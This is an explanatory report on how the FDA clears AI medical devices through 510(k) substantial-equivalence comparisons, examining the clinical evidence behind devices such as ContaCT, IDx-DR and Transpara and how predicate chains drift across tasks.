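# AI medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices: clinical evidence, safety record and lessons for general-purpose models

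## How can a medical device reach patients by comparison with an earlier one?

AI medical devices are products that use machine learning or a related technique for a medical purpose. Many are programs that mark possible tumours or bleeds on a scan; others are scanners with an AI component. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which of them may go on sale, and it has authorised about 96% of those on its public list through 510(k) clearance. The FDA clears a device this way when it finds the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device.

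A 510(k) clearance means that FDA reviewers have compared a new device with an earlier one, called the predicate, and concluded that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. It does not mean that the new device makes patients healthier, or that anyone tested it on patients before it went on sale. Some makers do run such studies, but they can often get clearance without them.

The route dates from the Medical Device Amendments, which became law on 28 May 1976. Congress told the FDA to sort every type of device then on sale into three classes, according to how much control each needed. Any later device fell automatically into the highest class, where its maker had to prove that it was safe and effective. Under that rule alone, a slightly altered thermometer would have needed the same review as a new heart valve, so Congress exempted new devices that were substantially equivalent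 to a type sold before that date, or to a later type that the FDA had since moved into a lower class. A maker claims the exemption by notifying the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device, under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers and its own reviewers, explains that the review both gives permission to sell the new device and puts it in the same class as its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with.

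### Three classes and three routes

Class I devices need only general controls, which include registration, record-keeping, good manufacturing practice and a ban on misleading labels. Most of them don't need a 510(k). For Class II devices, general controls are not enough, but the FDA knows enough about the type to write special controls, which are requirements for every device of that type, such as particular tests or patient registries. Class III covers devices for which the FDA lacks the information to write adequate controls and which either sustain life, are very important for preventing ill health, or could pose an unreasonable risk. A device's class therefore depends on both how dangerous it is and how well the FDA understands that type of device.

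Class III devices typically need premarket approval (PMA). The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, on the device's own evidence, and a resemblance to some earlier product does not settle the matter. (The FDA long made an exception for certain Class III types from before 1976, which could go through 510(k) until the agency formally called for PMAs.)

De Novo classification is a route between PMA and 510(k) for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. A maker can ask for it directly, or after the FDA has turned down a 510(k). If the agency agrees, the device goes into Class I or II and can serve as a predicate for others. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a physician looking at the image, entered the market this way in April 2018.

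### The equivalence decision, step by step

Congress first defined substantial equivalence in law in 1990, codifying what FDA reviewers were already doing. A new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. Its technological characteristics may differ from the predicate's only if they raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and there is information showing that the device is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one. The FDA turned this definition into a flowchart in its 2014 guidance.

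Reviewers start with the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison. Nearly any Class I or II device legally on the market can serve as one, including a device that was itself cleared through 510(k). Clearances can therefore form long chains in which devices grow less and less like the original, which researchers call predicate creep. The law excludes devices that the FDA took off the market on its own initiative and devices that a court found misbranded or adulterated. A maker's own recall does not disqualify a device, and the FDA encourages but does not require applicants to mention whether their predicate has had a design-related recall. A maker may cite several predicates if they share an intended use, but it may not use a split predicate, which takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different intended use.

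The next consideration is intended use, meaning the general purpose of the device. The indications for use are narrower and name the disease and the patients. They may differ from the predicate's as long as they stay within the same general purpose. The FDA gives the example of a surgical tool cleared to ablate, or destroy, heart tissue, which its maker now wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The agency requires a PMA even though the tool has hardly changed, because nobody had to show that the earlier version cured anything and the more extensive burning causes injuries of its own. FDA reviewers also look closely at a move from diagnosis to screening, or from hospital to home. Even so, only about 10% of the agency's findings of non-equivalence came from a new intended use.

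If the intended use matches, reviewers compare the devices' materials, design, energy source, software and other technological features. If these are the same, the devices are equivalent and the flowchart ends. Identical devices are rare, so for most applications reviewers must also decide whether the differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA uses this phrase for significant concerns that did not apply to the predicate. Replacing a mechanical embryo-dissection tool with an electrical one raises such a question because heat might harm the embryo. A new coating on an artificial knee does not, because with any coating, reviewers would ask whether the body tolerates it and whether the implant stays fixed.

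The result of the comparison depends heavily on how broadly the question is worded. The question of whether a program finds lesions accurately applies equally to a neural network and to the hand-written rules that preceded it, but the narrower question of whether the program will fail on scanners missing from its training data may never have arisen for the predicate. The FDA reported in 2014 that it rarely refused equivalence at this step.

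Reviewers then check the data, asking first whether the maker's test methods are acceptable and then whether the results demonstrate equivalence. The more the devices differ in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness, the more evidence the maker needs. The guidance includes an invented application for a stapler inserted through the mouth to treat acid reflux. In the example, the maker studied 72 patients, without a control group, and compared the results with those of the published trial of the predicate. Median symptom scores improved by 79.3% with the new device and 79.2% with the predicate. Chest pain affected 32% of patients with the new device and 17% with the predicate, while abdominal pain affected 5% and 44% respectively. The summary concludes that the safety profiles are similar. A device can therefore be judged equivalent as a whole even if it has a worse result on one measure.

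If a device fails for lack of data, its manufacturer can submit a new 510(k) with better data. If it fails because it has no predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety, the manufacturer must use the De Novo or PMA pathway instead.

### Equivalence is not the same as safety

The US Supreme Court considered what a clearance means in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr had sued Medtronic after her pacemaker's lead, the wire that connects it to the heart, failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as substantially equivalent to earlier ones, and Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device blocked her claims under state law. The Court rejected the argument, reasoning that the FDA had examined whether the lead was equivalent to earlier ones, not whether its design was safe. The Court also noted that an average PMA review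 took about 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k).

That clearance came before Congress wrote "as safe and effective" into the definition, so the contrast is slightly weaker today. The FDA maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision. It also acknowledges that the 510(k) standard is comparative, while a PMA rests on an independent demonstration. Its 510(k) reviewers, it acknowledges, rely in part on the agency's earlier judgement of the predicate. If that judgement was sound, the comparison extends it to the new device. For a predicate from before 1976, however, the agency judged a whole type of device when it classified it, and the particular product may have gone on sale without any reviewer assessing it.

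Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, describes the route as "specifically designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing". This overstates what the statute does, since the FDA can demand data whenever a difference in technology calls for it. Kim's other objection is stronger. A machine-learned model is a set of statistical relations drawn from data, and Kim doubts that comparing its features with those of an older, pre-AI product can reveal much about how it will behave.

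### When the FDA asks for clinical data

FDA reviewers usually start with the least demanding evidence. They first consider whether a description of the device is enough, then whether bench tests or laboratory studies on clinical samples would be, then animal or biocompatibility studies where those apply. They ask for clinical data when none of these is enough. Very few applications rely on description alone.

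The "least burdensome" provision, which Congress added in 1997, underlies this sequence. When a new device differs in technology from its predicate, the FDA may request only the information necessary to decide whether the two are equivalent. Congress later defined "necessary" as the minimum that would support a finding of equivalence. The provision does not change the standard for equivalence, but it requires every request to relate to that standard. The FDA therefore has little ground to insist on a trial of whether a program saves lives, unless the answer bears on the program's equivalence to its predicate.

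FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft issued for comment and not for implementation, lists the usual reasons for requesting clinical data: a difference in the indications for use, a difference in technology, a question that non-clinical tests cannot settle, and a new or increased risk found with the predicate. The 2014 guidance gives an example that is close to AI. If a maker changes how software analyses a patient's anatomy or physiology, in a pulse oximeter for instance, the FDA may want a test on patients to confirm that the new version performs like the old.

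In 2014 the FDA said it asked for clinical data in under 10% of the 510(k)s reviewed by its Office of Device Evaluation. A different office reviewed radiology devices, the category that now includes most AI devices, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the agency asks for clinical data on AI devices.

### What counts as evidence, and as clinical data

People often mean different things by "clinical evidence" when they argue about whether AI devices have it. The kinds of study below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

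| Evidence | What the investigators do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone test | Run the software on cases with known answers, with no clinician involved | What clinicians do with the output |
| Reader study | Have clinicians interpret cases with and without the software | Whether any gain survives in ordinary practice |
| Prospective study | Enrol patients first, then collect the data | Whether the device caused any improvement, if there is no comparison group |
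| Randomised trial | Let chance decide who gets the device | Whether patients benefit, if the trial measures only accuracy or speed |
| Patient outcomes | Record what happens to the patients themselves | Whether the device is responsible, if the study is not randomised |

The order of the rows is only approximate, because patient outcomes are something a study measures, while the other rows describe ways of running a study. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gives mortality, morbidity and readmissions as examples of patient outcomes. A registry can record deaths without randomising anyone, and a randomised trial can measure only how quickly a radiologist finishes a report. The strongest evidence is a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes. Standalone tests and reader studies are usually retrospective, meaning that they use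 scans stored before the study began.

The FDA's category of clinical data does not follow this order. In the 2023 draft, the FDA includes clinical trials, published studies of comparable devices, registries, adverse-event databases and medical records. A maker can therefore submit clinical data without enrolling any patients. The agency excludes human factors tests, which examine whether people can operate a device properly.

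Prospective studies of patients and randomised trials clearly count as clinical data, whether or not they measure patient outcomes. Standalone tests and reader studies are harder to classify because the draft's open-ended list of examples includes neither. For laboratory diagnostics, the 2014 guidance places studies of accuracy on clinical samples at the stage before clinical data, and running software on stored scans is much the same. But a stored scan is also part of a medical record, which the draft does list. Two researchers could therefore read the same test report and reasonably disagree about whether the device was supported by clinical data.

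### The FDA's list of AI devices

Counts of AI devices usually come from the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, a public list that the agency updates from time to time. The FDA publishes no breakdown by route, but each submission number shows the route by its prefix, which is K for 510(k), DEN for De Novo and P for PMA. *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (2026), by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, sorted the list this way on 5 September 2026. Of 1,614 entries, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k)s, 40 (2.5%) were De Novo classifications and 21 (1.3%) were PMAs.

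These numbers come from a consultancy, not the agency, but other counts are similar. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives a similar total and also finds that 510(k) is the most common route. Kim also found 96%, using an earlier total of just over 1,200.

The total is harder to interpret than the share. Each entry is an authorisation, and one product can have several. IntuitionLabs cites an academic taxonomy that found 736 distinct devices behind 1,016 authorisations up to 2024. The FDA also warns that the list is incomplete. Agency staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, so they can miss a device whose summary doesn't use those terms. Other devices are added late. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the list held 691 devices on 19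 October 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decisions up to that date. Much of the AI used in health care is not on the list at all, because the FDA regulates only a subset of it as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

About 76% of the entries are in radiology. GE HealthCare has the most authorisations in radiology AI, with 120, followed by Siemens Healthineers with 89 and Philips with 50, and all three companies make imaging equipment. AuntMinnie's *GE Healthcare tops FDA AI device list* includes the Voluson 22, an ultrasound machine, and Air Recon DL, a product for MRI, among GE's entries. A statistic about the whole list therefore combines programs that look for disease with imaging hardware in which AI is one component among many, and the lack of a patient study matters much more for some of these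 products than for others.

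## What evidence must an AI device show to be cleared?

An AI device's type largely determines what its maker has to test. Software that looks for tumours and software that removes noise from scans can both go through 510(k), but FDA reviewers usually want diagnostic accuracy figures for tumour detection and often do without them for noise removal. A typical application contains documents on how the company built and checked its software, a standalone test on stored cases and, for some types, a reader study, but no patient trial.

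The software documents include a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong, how serious and how likely each problem is, and what the company did about it. They also link every requirement to a test that the program passed. These tests show that the program does what its designers specified, but it could still read scans badly.

The standalone test compares the program's output with correct answers, called the reference standard, which usually come from experts. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. Most programs give each case a score and flag those above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than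 a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The test cases should come from different patients than the training cases, and preferably from different hospitals, or the result will overstate how well the program performs.

FDA reviewers generally expect a reader study when a clinician has to interpret the output. These studies usually include a far higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, and the readers often lack the patient's history. Some makers of software for detecting polyps during colonoscopy have gone further and compared two groups of patients prospectively.

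### Special controls as rules of evidence

For Class II devices, the special controls set out which of these tests a maker needs. The FDA published the rules for three kinds of radiology software on the same day in January 2020. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved several kinds of CADe, which marks possible findings, from Class III to Class II. *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Software for Lesions Suspicious for Cancer* (2020) covers CADx, which helps to characterise a lesion. *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers CADt, which brings urgent scans to a clinician's attention. The table also includes the agency's rule for software that diagnoses eye disease.

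| Type | Origin of the rule | What the maker must show | Tests in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADe | Reclassification of existing devices, 2020 | Clinicians read images better with the device | Standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable" |
| CADx | QuantX, a De Novo device of 2017 | Clinicians read images better with the device | Tests of readers' performance and a standalone test |
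| CADt | ContaCT, a De Novo device of 2018 | "Effective triage", such as faster review of urgent scans | Standalone test and a test of triage |
| Retinal diagnostic software | IDx-DR, a De Novo device of 2018 | Accuracy under the expected conditions of use | Clinical performance testing and a test of whether training works |

The requirement to show that a device improves reading makes a reader study hard to avoid, although the phrase "as applicable" in the CADe rule allows some flexibility. Triage software does not have to meet this requirement. None of the four rules sets a numerical pass mark or requires evidence that patients recover better or live longer.

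One commenter asked the FDA to make CADe manufacturers collect data after sale. The agency refused, though it kept its power to order studies of Class II devices after sale under certain conditions. It noted that it had regulated CADe devices for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies. In the previous ten years it had received no adverse-event reports about them, and it knew of one recall, over a device that went on sale without approval. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, however, because a radiologist who overlooks a tumour that the software also failed to mark has no obvious reason to blame the software.

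### ContaCT: a test on 300 stored scans

Viz.ai's ContaCT checks CT scans of blood vessels for blockages of a main artery in the brain (large vessel occlusions). If it detects a possible blockage, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone while radiologists read the scan as usual. The FDA decision summary describes the evidence, and Innolitics, a medical-software consultancy, provides a copy (*ContaCT*, 2018).

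Viz.ai obtained 300 stored scans from two US sites, about half of them with an occlusion. Neuroradiologists supplied the reference standard, and an additional one settled disagreements. The study excluded scans with metal in the brain, missing slices, badly timed contrast dye or slices thicker than 0.625 millimetres. ContaCT flagged 87.8% of the occlusions (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and left 89.6% of the other scans unflagged (83.7% to 93.9%), with an AUC of 0.91.

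The even split between positive and negative cases makes alerts look more reliable than they would be in a hospital where fewer scans show an occlusion. With this sensitivity and specificity, about 89% of alerts are correct when half the scans show an occlusion, but about 48% would be correct if one in ten did.

Viz.ai also compared how long ContaCT took to send an alert after a scan with how long radiologists had taken to notify a specialist. Only 85 of the 300 radiology reports recorded the notification time, and 44 of those were for occlusions that ContaCT had detected. In these 44 cases, the radiologists took 58.7 minutes on average and ContaCT took 7.3. ContaCT was faster in 42 of them.

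This comparison leaves out every occlusion that ContaCT missed, for which the software would have sent no alert. FDA reviewers acknowledged that this selection might introduce bias, but assumed that the 51-minute gap was large enough to outweigh it. The software's times came from a test run, while the radiologists' times came from real work, and an alert on a phone does not mean that a specialist has looked at the scan. To connect faster alerts with patients' health, the summary cites published research in which each minute saved before treatment brought an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life, but nobody measured whether ContaCT's patients received treatment sooner.

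Viz.ai ran no reader study, reasoning that the device gives no diagnostic output beyond the alert. The FDA saw little risk in this, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of a specialist's time and a missed occlusion leaves the patient with the same care as without the device. That argument holds only if staff who receive no alert work as quickly as they would without it. But the FDA itself listed the risk that alerts about some patients could push other patients' scans down the queue.

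### IDx-DR: a study of 900 patients

IDx-DR, which the FDA classified two months later, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). It reports whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist. Since no physician checks the images, an error can directly affect a decision about the patient.

The maker, IDx, enrolled 900 adults at 10 primary care sites. All had diabetes, and none had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The people who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the patients during the same visit, and three expert readers at an independent reading centre graded them without seeing the software's results. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces the results from the FDA's summary.

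Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 819 had usable results from both the software and the reading centre. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures exceeded the thresholds set in advance, 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, although the confidence interval for sensitivity (81.9% to 92.9%) includes values below the threshold. IDx also calculated that sensitivity would have been 80.7% in the worst case, if all 35 participants without a completed grading had had the disease.

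IDx recruited some patients with poorly controlled blood sugar so that the study would include enough cases of disease. Correcting for this barely changed the results, with sensitivity falling to 87.2%. In a separate test, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them.

ContaCT and IDx-DR therefore have almost identical sensitivity and specificity, but IDx-DR's figures are better evidence of how it performs in ordinary use. Novice photographers took the images of patients in a clinic, and the study also counted how often the software could produce no answer. ContaCT was tested on scans that had already passed a technical filter. However, the IDx-DR study measured accuracy, and nobody followed the participants to find out whether earlier detection saved their sight.

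### What later devices had to bring

The FDA turned each of these applications into a rule for the devices that followed, so later makers of triage software could also skip a reader study. *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes standalone testing as the main way of evaluating these devices. For example, the maker of BriefCase, which flags a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, tested it on 619 cases and reported a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 90.8% and an AUC of 0.969, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*. The software took 13.1 seconds to produce an alert, but how much sooner a clinician looks at the scan also depends on how many radiologists are on duty and how many urgent cases are waiting.

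The FDA uses a fixed performance goal for some triage software. Its *Product Classification* page for programs that prioritise scans with suspected lesions (product code QFM) says they establish effective triage through high sensitivity and specificity, with ">95% AUC". ContaCT, the original device, had an AUC of 0.91 and would have missed that goal. The page for ContaCT's code, QAS, gives no number, although both codes fall under the same regulation. Later devices under QFM therefore face a higher accuracy standard than ContaCT met, but they can use a high accuracy score in place of a measured time saving.

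Other goals appear only in the files of particular devices. Innolitics lists them for a chest X-ray triage device and for Viz ICH, Viz.ai's later program for bleeding in the brain. Clairity's software, which the FDA classified through De Novo in 2025, estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. Innolitics (2025) describes its main study as retrospective, with 77,511 examinations from 44,112 patients.

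| Device | Task | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT | Blocked artery in the brain | Blacked out in the public summary | Sensitivity 87.8%, specificity 89.6% |
| IDx-DR | Diabetic eye disease | Sensitivity 85.0%, specificity 82.5% | 87.4% and 89.5% |
| Viz ICH | Bleeding in the brain | Sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% | 93% and 90% |
| Chest X-ray triage device | Collapsed lung | AUC above 0.95; lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity above 85% | AUC 0.963; lower limits 85.6% and 88.2% |
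| Clairity | Five-year risk of breast cancer | AUC of 0.64 | 0.70 |

The goals are hard to compare across tasks. A collapsed lung is visible on an X-ray, but a cancer that appears four years after a mammogram may have left little trace on it, so a goal of 0.64 is not necessarily lax. The choice of statistic also matters. The lower end of the chest X-ray device's confidence interval had to be above the goal, and IDx-DR would have failed under that rule.

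Fixed performance goals are also poorly suited to a route that clears devices by comparison. A maker can meet such a goal without testing the predicate on the same scans, and nobody can tell from scores on different sets of scans which of two devices is better.

Makers of successors to IDx-DR face a stricter rule. They must supply clinical performance data, test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, and measure how results vary with the operator and the camera. A maker would struggle to do all this with stored photographs alone. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page lists five later clearances for this type of device, two each for AEYE Health and Digital Diagnostics (the new name of IDx) and one for Eyenuk. AEYE Health's 2022 device has nearly the same indications as IDx-DR and uses the same camera, and Innolitics (2022) notes a study in which novice operators could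 use it.

The retinal rule does not require the clinical data to come from a new study, so a maker could rely on an old study when it updates its own program. The rule does require a protocol that defines the level of technical change that could affect safety or effectiveness. IDx wrote such a protocol for its original device, and a change above that level requires a new 510(k).

A first device can therefore reduce the evidence its successors need by establishing that one kind of test is unnecessary, or increase it by making a demanding study part of the rule. The difference partly reflects risk, since IDx-DR replaces a physician's reading and ContaCT does not. But successors to ContaCT must still submit their own test results. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review, citing variable performance and the risk of false results, according to *FDA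 denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### AI that changes the image

Many AI products in radiology reconstruct images from a scanner's raw signals or sharpen existing images, but do not interpret them. They can shorten an MRI scan or reduce the radiation dose from CT. Their makers often claim only a general use, such as producing images of the whole body. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA can clear such devices based on laboratory tests and overall assessments of image quality, generally without data on any particular diagnosis. The five authors work at the FDA, but the paper gives their own views, not the agency's policy.

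They offer three reasons. First, the agency wants to ask for consistent evidence from products of the same type, including those that predate AI. Second, doctors use a scanner for so many purposes that a clinical study of each would conflict with the "least burdensome" principle. Third, numerical measures of image quality may be an alternative to clinical testing. However, a maker that wants to claim a particular use, such as finding liver tumours, must supply data for it.

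The third reason is the weakest, and the paper itself contains the evidence against it. Investigators can judge an image by how well readers perform a task with it, by asking radiologists to rate it on a scale (often from 1 to 5), or by calculating a statistic. One common statistic is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical difference between the pixels of an image and those of a reference image:

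RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here N is the number of pixels, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two images. Because the formula averages over the whole image, a small lesion hardly affects the result. If a program erases a lesion of 25 pixels, each 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, from an image of 256 by 256 pixels and leaves everything else perfect, the RMSE is about 0.4. An image that keeps the lesion but has random noise of 5 grey levels throughout has an RMSE of about 5, so the image without the lesion scores much better.

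Delfino and colleagues show the same effect in a brain MRI to which they added an artificial lesion. They simulated scans that collected a quarter and an eighth of the usual data, then reconstructed each with a conventional method and a neural network. Both methods preserved the lesion at a quarter of the data and lost it at an eighth. At an eighth, the conventional image was obviously poor, but the network's image looked good enough for a diagnosis. It also had a lower RMSE than the conventional image made from a quarter of the data, which still showed the lesion.

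Jensen and colleagues studied CT scans of patients whose cancer had spread to the liver. Three radiologists rated low-dose images reconstructed with AI slightly higher than conventional images at the standard dose (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), and the AI images had less noise relative to the signal. But the radiologists found 159 of 161 lesions in the conventional images and only 136 in the AI ones. Because the AI images also used less radiation, the study can't separate the software's effect from that of the lower dose. But it shows that ratings and noise measurements can both improve while detection gets worse.

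A neural network's reconstruction of a scan can also lead to false findings, as in one case where a young man's hip cartilage wrongly appeared damaged. Developers commonly train these networks to optimise the same kinds of statistics that testers later use, so a flaw that those statistics don't capture can go undetected in both training and testing.

The argument about burden is stronger, because no company could run a clinical study for every use of a scanner, but it doesn't justify testing none of them. Image readers could test a diagnostic task without enrolling patients by looking for small, faint lesions in phantoms, which are artificial test objects containing a known number of lesions. Consistency with older products is a doubtful reason when the new ones fail differently. Conventional reconstruction tends to fail visibly, which warns the radiologist, and a test suited to that kind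 of failure can miss a convincing image from which a tumour has disappeared.

### What the public summary leaves out

FDA reviewers see the whole application, but the public usually sees only a summary. ContaCT's summary reports that the device exceeded its goals for sensitivity and specificity, but the goals are redacted as "(b) (4)", the code for trade secrets and confidential business information. Readers therefore can't tell whether the device passed narrowly or easily. IDx-DR's summary, by contrast, gives its thresholds in full.

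Summaries of later devices can contain much less. The public summary for a new version of Viz.ai's ContaCT, cleared in 2022, lacks details of the standalone test and the reference standard, according to Innolitics, which refers readers to the original application for the first studies. The summary for Overjet's 2023 dental software, a CADe device, describes the reference standard for the test sets, a consensus of three root-canal specialists, but Innolitics (2023) points out that it does not explain who labelled the training images.

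These gaps affect every outside count of how many AI devices have clinical evidence. The confidential file may contain a study that the summary omits, so a count may be too low. It may also be too high if a researcher counts a study of an old version as evidence for the new one. Even a detailed summary may not make clear whether a standalone test counts as clinical data. ContaCT's summary lists the test on 300 stored scans under "nonclinical performance data", then refers back to it under "Summary of Clinical Information".

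## How far do chains of AI devices move from where they began?

Some AI devices are very different from the device that started their chain. A program that finds collapsed lungs was cleared for the US market by comparison with one that finds broken bones, and a breast cancer program by comparison with one that reads wrist X-rays. Both makers also tested their software on its new task, which weakens the criticism of predicate creep but doesn't fully answer it.

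Concern that chains of devices drift from their starting point is older than medical AI. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a cycle in which each new device differs slightly from its predicate, for instance in its materials, its power source or the part of the body it is meant for. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces a recalled DePuy hip implant back through 95 devices and more than five decades. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traces 61 surgical mesh devices back to two products and reports no new trial data behind the clearances. Chains of software can drift too. *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) describes a test, cleared in 2008, that compares gene activity in a tumour with that of 15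 common cancers to identify where the tumour started. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disease, whose own predicate was a kit that screens for illicit drugs. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

### Predicates without AI

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) maps the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021 and records what each device did. More than a third descended from a device without AI in the first generation. In radiology and haematology, some chains had no AI predicate more recent than 2001. Tasks changed frequently along the chains, especially in radiology, and Muehlematter and colleagues regard this as a safety concern.

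The pattern was much the same in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised that year, 159 of them through 510(k). The investigators identified a main predicate for 155. Some devices shared a predicate, so there were 141 different predicates, and 50 of these (35%) had no AI. The true share may be lower, because the investigators counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list of AI devices, which is incomplete.

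A predicate without AI isn't necessarily a sign of creep. If a company adds AI reconstruction to an MRI scanner and compares it with last year's scanner, the purpose hasn't changed. Kim's doubt about comparing a machine-learned model with a pre-AI product still applies. A change of task is a separate problem that can arise even when every device in the chain uses AI.

The predicates in the 2024 group were also young. Their median age was 2.2 years, and more than half dated from 2022 or 2023. AI predicates were newer than the others (1.9 years against 2.8). If every link were about 2.2 years, a chain would pass through four or five generations in a decade, though the investigators traced only one generation back. Two years is little time for a device's faults to emerge in ordinary use. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had been cleared through 510(k), so nearly all the new devices relied on a comparison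 with a device the FDA had also judged by comparison.

Only 14 of the 141 predicates were cited for more than one device in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* treats this as evidence that most predicates have a single successor, but one year of clearances can't show that. Several other companies may have cited the same predicate in earlier years, and some AI devices have become popular predicates.

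### Twenty-five devices with two ancestors

In the preprint *Beyond the Black Box*, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the chains further back. They took the 298 radiology AI devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) by October 2023 and excluded 200 that manage or process images. They then used submission numbers to follow each of the other 98 back to the start of its chain. The last row of the table covers software that both detects and characterises findings (CADe/x).

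| Type | Devices | Start of the chain | Devices whose function did not match the predicate's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADt (triage) | 67 | ContaCT | 0 |
| CADe (detection) | 6 | RapidScreen RS-2000 | 0 |
| CADx (diagnosis) | 8 | QuantX | 6 |
| CADe/x (both) | 17 | Mostly OsteoDetect | 4 |

The CADe result is easy to accept because all six devices read chest images, mainly to find lung nodules. Their ancestor also went through the more demanding PMA route, as its submission number shows.

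The figure of zero for triage software is harder to believe. ContaCT looks for blocked arteries in CT scans of the brain, but by Youssef and colleagues' own count, only 31 of the 67 triage devices deal with the brain. Innolitics' *Critical Care Suite* (2019) records that the FDA cleared one of the others, GE's Critical Care Suite, in 2019 to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Any chain that leads from a brain scan to a chest X-ray must change organ and type of image somewhere. The result holds only if "function" means moving urgent cases up the queue, whatever the emergency. But if the preprint had defined the other types as broadly, comparing a breast program with a wrist program would not have counted as a mismatch, since both help a clinician find and assess abnormalities.

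The preprint also wrongly calls QuantX a program for mammograms. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *QuantX* (2017), describes a program that helps radiologists assess breast lesions on MRI. It can display mammograms, but the FDA says it is "not intended for primary interpretation" of them. The mistake affects individual comparisons, such as the one with Avenda Health's prostate cancer software, which cites QuantX as its predicate. That software also works on MRI, so only the organ changed, not the type of image.

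The rest of the QuantX family is just as varied after the mistake is corrected. According to Youssef and colleagues, QuantX's direct successors include Optellum's software for lung nodules on CT and Brainomix 360 e-ASPECTS, which reads CT scans of the brain. A third successor, Koios DS for Breast, assesses breast lesions on ultrasound. It then became the predicate for EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, so the chain went from breast MRI to the heart in two steps.

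### From the wrist to the breast

OsteoDetect, made by Imagen Technologies, marks fractures of the distal radius, the wrist end of a forearm bone. It works only on X-rays of adults, and the FDA warns that it isn't designed to find any other fracture. Innolitics' *OsteoDetect* (2018) reproduces the FDA's account of a reader study in which 24 clinicians interpreted 200 stored cases with and without the software. Their average AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.889 when they used it.

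The FDA classified OsteoDetect through De Novo on 24 May 2018. As with any De Novo device, the agency had to define a new device type, and it made the type far broader than the product. It covers software that helps clinicians detect, locate and characterise "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings" on medical images. Youssef and colleagues describe the type as covering only fractures, which makes later moves beyond fractures look more irregular than they were.

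About a month later, on 27 June, the FDA received an application from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical for Transpara, which marks possible cancers on screening mammograms. ScreenPoint named OsteoDetect as the predicate. The agency cleared Transpara on 21 November, according to the FDA's database, less than six months after OsteoDetect.

In its public summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Transpara* (2018), ScreenPoint acknowledged that Transpara and OsteoDetect look for different findings, on different images, in different patients. The company argued that these differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness because both programs assist a clinician who is reading an image, and both have the same main risks, false positives and false negatives. It said the special controls for OsteoDetect's type already address those risks.

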